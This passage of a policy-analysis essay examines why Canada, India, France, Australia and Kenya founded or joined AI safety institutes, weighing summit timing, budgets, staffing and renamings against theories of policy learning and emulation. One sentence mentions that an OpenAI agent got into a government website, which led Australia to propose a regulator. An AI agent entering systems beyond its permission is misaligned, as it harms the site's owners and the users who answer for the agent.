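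| Country | Announcement | Next summit or network meeting | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 12 November 2024 | Network launch, San Francisco, 21 November 2024 | 9 |
| India | 30 January 2025 | Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | 11 |
| France | 31 January 2025 | Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | 10 |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | Network meeting, San Diego, first week of December 2025 | 6 to 12 |
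| Kenya | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

This timing is very unlikely to be chance. Four such meetings took place between the start of November 2024 and the end of December 2025, in San Francisco, Paris, Vancouver and San Diego. The 12 days before each meeting make up 48 of the period's 426 days, or 11%. If governments had picked their dates at random, the chance of all four announcements falling on those days would be about 1 in 6,000. That figure somewhat overstates how unlikely the timing was, because the 12-day limit was set using the announcement dates, and France and India were preparing for the same summit. Counting those two countries' announcements as one still gives a chance of about 1 in 700.

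Araujo and colleagues also noted in October 2024 that both summits held by then had included announcements about institutes. Before the network's launch, CSIS suggested that France might announce its own institute at the Paris summit, as South Korea had done in Seoul.

But officials who have worked on something for months often finish it when their minister needs something to announce at a summit. Canada's deputy prime minister promised the money for an institute on 7 April 2024, more than seven months before it launched. India held its consultation 126 days before the Paris summit. In France, LNE and Inria had begun their partnership on evaluation the previous May. The dates therefore show that these governments wanted an audience, but are much weaker evidence of why they wanted an institute.

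The date Canadian ministers committed to an institute is better evidence of their motives than its launch date, because Britain had not yet published any test results that could have persuaded them. British officials may have briefed them privately, although the two countries did not formalise their partnership on AI safety until May.

The timing of Australia's institute may have had nothing to do with the San Diego meeting. The institute was part of the National AI Plan, which the government published in December 2025.

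### What did they keep, and what did they change?

A government that had studied the first institutes should have kept some features, changed others and been able to explain why. All four announced institutes kept the British institute's most obvious feature, its lack of power to regulate, but otherwise they differ a good deal. Canada and India chose a small office with work spread among universities and other bodies, and France brought together four existing organisations. Only Australia put a team of specialists inside a ministry, much as Britain had.

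France departed furthest from the British model, and did so knowingly, since Le Voyer could explain how INESIA's job differed from its foreign counterparts'. But the stated reasons were domestic, and nobody in the government said the British design had failed at anything.

Canada's reasons were similar. Brooks reported that at the launch, CIFAR's president, Stephen Toope, said the research programme would draw on the country's strong community of AI scientists. This is a good reason to fund universities, but the government could have given it even if no other country had founded an institute.

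Sahiba, who worked outside the Indian government, made the fullest comparison of foreign institutes. The ministry has not settled its institute's scope, so it is impossible to tell which foreign lessons it accepted.

Australia had the most experience to draw on, but it did not apply one of the plainest lessons when it founded its institute without a statute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute and gave it a new purpose, partly to protect American companies from foreign regulation. The personal blog hey.paris argued that this could happen because the institute existed only at the president's discretion, and that an Australian institute should have a basis in law. The Australian government may have judged that waiting for Parliament would take too long, but it did not say so.

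The jobs that Australia advertised are better evidence of learning. The same blog quoted advertisements for people to work on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, hacking, influence operations and loss of control over AI. British and American testers had worked on several of these dangers. Whoever wrote the advertisements knew what the first institutes did, even if the ministers never mentioned it.

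These governments look rather like the ones in Lee and Strang's study. They noticed the attractive part of the first institutes' record, that a small office could earn international respect without a new law. They said very little in public about the main weakness, that companies could refuse to hand over a model. Only Australia has since proposed to correct this, and it did so after an OpenAI agent got into a government website.

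### How long did it take, and how much did it cost?

Governments that mainly want to announce an institute have less reason to act quickly afterwards. The next table shows the months from each announcement to early December 2026, with Britain for comparison. A test counts only if the institute published it as its own work, so the network's joint exercises are excluded.

| Country | Named head | Staff at work | First test of its own | Budget per year |
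|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Already in post | Already in post | 7 months | About £50 million |
| Canada | 1 month for the research programme; none named for the office | Numbers not published | None listed after almost 25 months | £5.6 million |
| France | No single head | Members' existing staff | None known after 22 months | Not published |
| India | None known after 22 months | None known | None known after 22 months | At most £0.4 million |
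| Australia | 5 to 6 months | 6 to 8 months | None known after 12 months | £3.7 million |
| Kenya | No institute | Four named testers in 2025 | No institute | Not published |

The budgets use rounded exchange rates of C$1.80, A$2 and 110 rupees (the rate Hindustan Times used) to the pound. They spread the original sums evenly across the years: C$50 million over five years in Canada, A$29.9 million over four in Australia, and 20.46 crore rupees over five in India. The Indian sum also has to pay for research projects, so India's figure is a maximum. The British figure is CSIS's estimate. Weatherall reports that Britain's 2025 spending review later gave its institute about A$460 million, or £230 million. She gives no period, but over three or four years that would be £58 million to £77 million a year.

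The part of Canada's institute that gives grants got going quickly. CIFAR had its two directors in place exactly one month after the launch (Brooks, 2024, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*). The part that would test models has no named head on its web page.

Britain's institute published its first results after seven months, but it inherited a taskforce that was already six months old. Counting from the start of the taskforce, Britain took 13 months. The United States took more than 12 months from its announcement to its first full account of a test. Australia's record after one year is therefore normal, and it is too early to draw conclusions from the missing test.

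Canada and India have had enough time. Money is a poor excuse in Canada's case, since Weatherall puts the budget of Singapore's institute at about A$11 million (£5.5 million) a year, almost exactly what Canada's gets. Singapore led or co-led the network's main exercises and ran the models, while Canada spent more than half of its money on outside research. That was a respectable choice for a country with so many good AI researchers, but it has left the government with little testing of its own.

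India's institute has less than 1% of the budget of Britain's, although the two economies are about the same size. Simmons and colleagues would expect this from a government that adopts an idea for its symbolic value. The small budget could also mean that the government planned to start small and move money to the institute later, as Abhishek Singh said it could. The lack of a director or team after 22 months is harder to explain as starting small, because the budget was more than enough to hire a handful of people.

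Some slowness is normal in new organisations. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison by a Brussels think tank, found in 2024 that many of the institutes were still being set up, and warned that their stated goals might differ from their visible work. A government that wanted to learn from results at that point had few to study outside Britain.

### What happened after Britain and the United States changed course?

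By June 2025 Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Shipan and Volden's finding that imitation fades is about governments that have yet to adopt a policy, and does not predict that adopters will give it up. Gilardi (2016) points out, however, that researchers can study how governments abandon policies the same way they study how governments adopt them. If the later countries had simply been following the leaders, one might expect them to do so again, by renaming their institutes or quietly letting them lapse.

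None of the later countries followed Britain in dropping the word "safety" from its institute's name. Canada's institute still uses the word, and Australia chose it nine months after Britain had given it up. Inertia may partly explain this, since a new name costs money and invites awkward questions, but it cannot explain Australia's choice, because Australia was naming a new institute.

Canada provides the best evidence of persistence. Carney's government turned towards the economic benefits of AI and could easily have cut the institute, but promised it another C$50 million. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) also recommits the institute to working with the British one.

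The institute also serves as a symbol. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that when somebody asked Solomon in September whether AI was an existential risk, he avoided a direct answer and pointed to the C$50 million as a sign that Canada had already acted. He did not cite any of the institute's findings. The same day he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation for developing safe AI. The Canadian government seems to want safety research, but it is not relying on its institute to do most of it.

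France carried on too, adopting INESIA's programme a year after the launch and agreeing to work with Germany. Britain and the United States had little influence on its direction. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, thought France and others had appeared to shift the Paris summit's focus away from safety. The French had already renamed the event the AI Action Summit in 2024. France was therefore changing the emphasis before Britain did, while founding an institute with *sécurité*, which can mean both safety and security, in its name.

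The other two cases are less informative. India's plan survived, but a plan with no staff is easy to keep. Kenya stayed in the network, which met again but published no more joint exercises after July 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the network's coordination "increasingly nominal" and attributes this to an American withdrawal from joint testing. That description fits the joint tests, which were the part of the network's work that Kenya had contributed to. It is too harsh on the network as a whole, because the American centre hosted the San Diego meeting and the members have agreed on guidance since then.

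### Were there other reasons?

Learning and emulation are not the only possibilities, and some of the others do quite well.

Domestic campaigns matter most in Australia, where campaigners had been asking for an institute for two years. In Canada, the think tank that recommended an institute did so in the same month as the budget, which left little time to change ministers' minds. But a campaign can also bring in a foreign idea, and anyone calling for an AI safety institute in late 2023 was asking for something Britain had just invented.

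Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted one of the AI summits, and each had announced an institute by the end of its own summit. Hosting best explains the timing of France's institute. It may also help explain the timing of India's, since Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit and India hosted the next one. But India's institute still had no director when that summit ended in February 2026, so hosting had produced only an announcement. Canada, Kenya and Australia have not hosted a summit.

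**Access to developers' models.** A government might found an institute to gain access to models, because developers would rather deal with an expert body than with a minister's office. This makes some sense, and Australia's institute soon had memoranda with several companies. Canada, however, launched its institute before deciding whether to ask for early access. The Logic also reported a suggestion that governments recognise each other's assessments, which would have weakened the case for testing in every country. A new institute also could not count on seeing what Britain and the United States saw. In March 2025, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* still offered only a tentative proposal on what the two should share with the rest of the network.

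Incidents don't explain why the institutes were created, because the shooting in Tumbler Ridge and the Medicare breach both came in 2026, after the institutes had been announced. Incidents did shape what happened later, most clearly Australia's plan for a regulator. The latest money for Canada's institute also came days after an attack on federal systems, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

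Governments may have set up institutes as a substitute for AI laws, because an institute is cheaper than regulation and annoys fewer companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) noted that Canada had an institute but its AI bill had failed. The order of events there counts against this explanation, because ministers had presented the institute and the bill as parts of one package. The explanation fits Australia very well, since the government gave up on a general AI law and then announced an institute.

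Coercion and competition, the remaining two mechanisms on Simmons and colleagues' list, have little support here. No country is known to have threatened another over an institute. The closest case is Kenya's partnership with the United States, which looks more like an invitation than a threat. An institute might reassure investors, but there is no sign that any of the five founded or joined one to win business from a rival.

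### Verdicts on the five countries

**Kenya** joined mainly for status and a voice, but then did more work than that motive required. Its stated aims were diplomatic, its invitation probably came from Washington, and its later AI bodies have no mandate to test models. Kenya did not set up a named institute, and would have gained little status from one, because the network admitted government-mandated offices and Kenya already had a seat. Status is a fairly safe explanation for the decision to join, but a weaker one for the work of the testers, who may have had their own reasons for doing it well.

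**India** is a clear case of emulation up to the announcement, even though it is not in the network. Countries emulate a group they want to belong to, and for India that group was probably the countries that lead discussion at the summits. Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued in June 2024 that an institute would keep India involved in these discussions, including at the next summit in France. They also gave practical reasons, such as building expertise and heading off burdensome regulation. They were writing from a think tank, so their essay is only a clue to what ministers thought.

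China, which is also outside the network, launched an association in February 2025 that it described as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Two large countries outside the network thus announced something comparable within a few weeks of each other, so the label evidently had value even for non-members.

India's government may instead have wanted a working institute and been too slow to build it. The whole IndiaAI Mission was slow to spend its money, and the 2024 consultation was serious, which both support this explanation. It is less convincing because the ministry has not settled the institute's scope in the 22 months since the consultation, and that work requires officials but no laboratory. If the institute has a director, a team and a published test in 2027, that would be a good reason to revise the verdict.

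**Canada** probably began by emulating other countries and has since become more serious. It chose to have an institute before there were results to learn from, launched it just in time for the San Francisco meeting, and explained it partly by the commitments made at Bletchley. But an institute suited Canada's strengths, and the government kept and enlarged it when it could easily have dropped it. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Canada also signed the Paris Call in November 2026, so it still cares about being seen as a member. The main uncertainty is what British officials told Canadian ones in private before April 2024. If they shared early results, learning played a larger part in Canada's decision.

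**France** fits neither explanation neatly. Its laboratories were testing AI long before Bletchley, two of them had a joint programme by May 2024, and regulators were going to need help with the EU's AI Act whatever Britain did. France could therefore have decided alone on most of what INESIA does, a possibility that Simmons and colleagues wanted researchers to rule out first. That explanation works less well for INESIA's name, timing and place in the network, because France was due to host dozens of governments ten days later and had good reason to show them an institute. This verdict is moderately secure, though a published budget for INESIA would make it easier to judge.

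**Australia** is the least likely of the five to have acted for the sake of appearances. It announced its institute 25 months after Britain did. By then, quick imitation should have faded, and the two leading countries had dropped the word "safety". Australia also had little status left to gain, because the University of Cape Town was already listing it among the members with a dedicated institute in August 2025, three months before it had one.

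Learning may have played a part. Australian teams had run models in both of the network's 2025 exercises, and officials who have tried to test an AI agent know more about the difficulties than they could learn from a foreign report. But no published document shows that this experience reached ministers or changed their minds. The abandoned AI law explains the timing better, and years of campaigning had made an institute the obvious thing to offer in its place. Domestic politics was therefore probably the main cause, with learning second. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on the order of events and no minister has confirmed it.
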